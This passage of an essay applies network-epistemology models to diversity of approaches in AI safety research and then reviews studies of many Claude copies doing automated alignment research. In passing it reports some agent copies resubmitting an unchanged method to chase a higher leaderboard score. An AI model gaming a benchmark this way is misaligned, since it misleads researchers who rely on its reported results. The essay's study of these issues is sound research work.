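An irreversible decision makes both kinds of error worse. A field that agreed too early could approve a system it should have stopped, and a field that was still arguing might have no useful advice to give when the decision came. The simulations mostly measure what groups conclude after thousands of rounds, so they are a poor guide to a community that may get only one chance to decide.

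On the other hand, AI safety researchers may not need to agree on a single approach. Zollman's agents must use one theory or the other, but the developers of an AI system can train it carefully, study its internal parts and monitor its behaviour all at once. When approaches are complementary, pursuing several has less of a downside, and nobody has to wait until one proves best. The field does need to agree on some things, such as whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

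### What the field could do

The remedy with the fewest drawbacks in the models is to pay some people to work on unpopular approaches while everyone continues to share results, as Wu and O'Connor recommend for science in general. In AI safety, doubling the eight jobs in agent foundations would take only about 1.3% of the technical jobs in the 2025 count. The field would lose that labour if the approach is hopeless, but otherwise the work may produce evidence that nobody else would have produced.

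Having one dominant philanthropic funder makes support for rival approaches easier to coordinate but also riskier, because one group of grantmakers would decide which ones to fund. A lottery among proposals that pass a basic check would reduce the dependence on their judgement, as would having more funders, provided they didn't all ask the same experts for advice. But money alone may not be enough for an approach that needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything.

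A second proposal, independent entry, is to encourage some newcomers to think about the problem before they read the standard texts. This would increase the number of independent starting opinions. In the simple model above, going from five such opinions to ten cuts the chance of abandoning the better theory from 23% to 11%, while going from 50 to 55 makes almost no difference. A few people might therefore be enough. The drawback is that newcomers who skip the literature waste effort repeating old mistakes. According to Ford, academic language researchers already complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods.

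Delayed sharing is the remedy closest to Zollman's original result, and it looks like the worst one for AI safety. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* found that it helps only under a narrow range of conditions. It also causes the longest delays where results are hardest to get, and it could be dangerous if one group kept quiet about harmful behaviour that other groups needed to know about. A short period of separate work is easier to defend. Two teams could assess the same model independently and then compare findings, which would protect against shared mistakes and delay the results only slightly.

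The field probably needs more links to people outside it to catch errors of argument. A critic who doesn't share a group's assumptions is more likely to notice them, and has less to lose by pointing them out if her job and funding come from somewhere else.

### Many copies of one researcher

Some alignment research no longer depends on people to choose each experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The copies ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

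Each copy was given a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight different training data received. When Anthropic left these suggestions out, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, scoring a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. The network models would predict this convergence in a group whose members all start from the same place, and a sentence or two of instructions was enough to prevent it.

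Chen and colleagues' study from August 2026, however, found that AI agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. Five copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten failures, sharing a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. Their methods converged strongly. On sycophancy, 98% had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Broader exploration was not associated with better results, and giving five copies different starting ideas from human researchers didn't help either.

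The two studies can both be right. If the literature already contains a good method and a benchmark measures progress well, the problem is easy in the bandit models' sense, and variety adds little. The copies also changed to a different kind of training on two of the failures once it performed better. Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting methods into broad families, so they could have missed useful variation within a family.

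When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the copies' score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, so less communication did not help in this single run. In another test, copies could use only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, and their benchmark scores were as good or better. In a separate audit based on simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The human ideas for these two failures had received slightly lower novelty ratings than the copies' ordinary ideas, so if the judge is reliable, unoriginality is not unique to machines.

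A shared leaderboard can also make everyone want to build on a method that was only lucky. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with some random error, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues say that their best scores, each chosen from roughly 150, are biased upwards for this reason. They also caught some copies resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The methods they reported did work on a separate benchmark and on larger models. In the April study, by contrast, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

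Language models could also make human researchers more alike, if they all ask the same model what to work on. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku, a smaller model, suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers. Two pairs of researchers received largely the same idea as each other. The overlap is modest, and both pairs worked in the same area. But swapping ideas between researchers would not have been a good way to reduce it. When the study matched the suggestions with other researchers, their average score for fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594, mainly because people were less able to understand them or carry them out.

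The risk is greatest in research that has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment involves many vague, hard-to-supervise tasks where human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. They expect automated researchers to make more undetected systematic errors than human researchers do, and warn that people could also make mistakes when combining the results.

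Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are only about as informative as two independent researchers. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are about as informative as nine. A company could run a thousand copies on a conceptual question and get a thousand reports that agree. Asking nine people who had never worked together might then teach it more than running another thousand copies.
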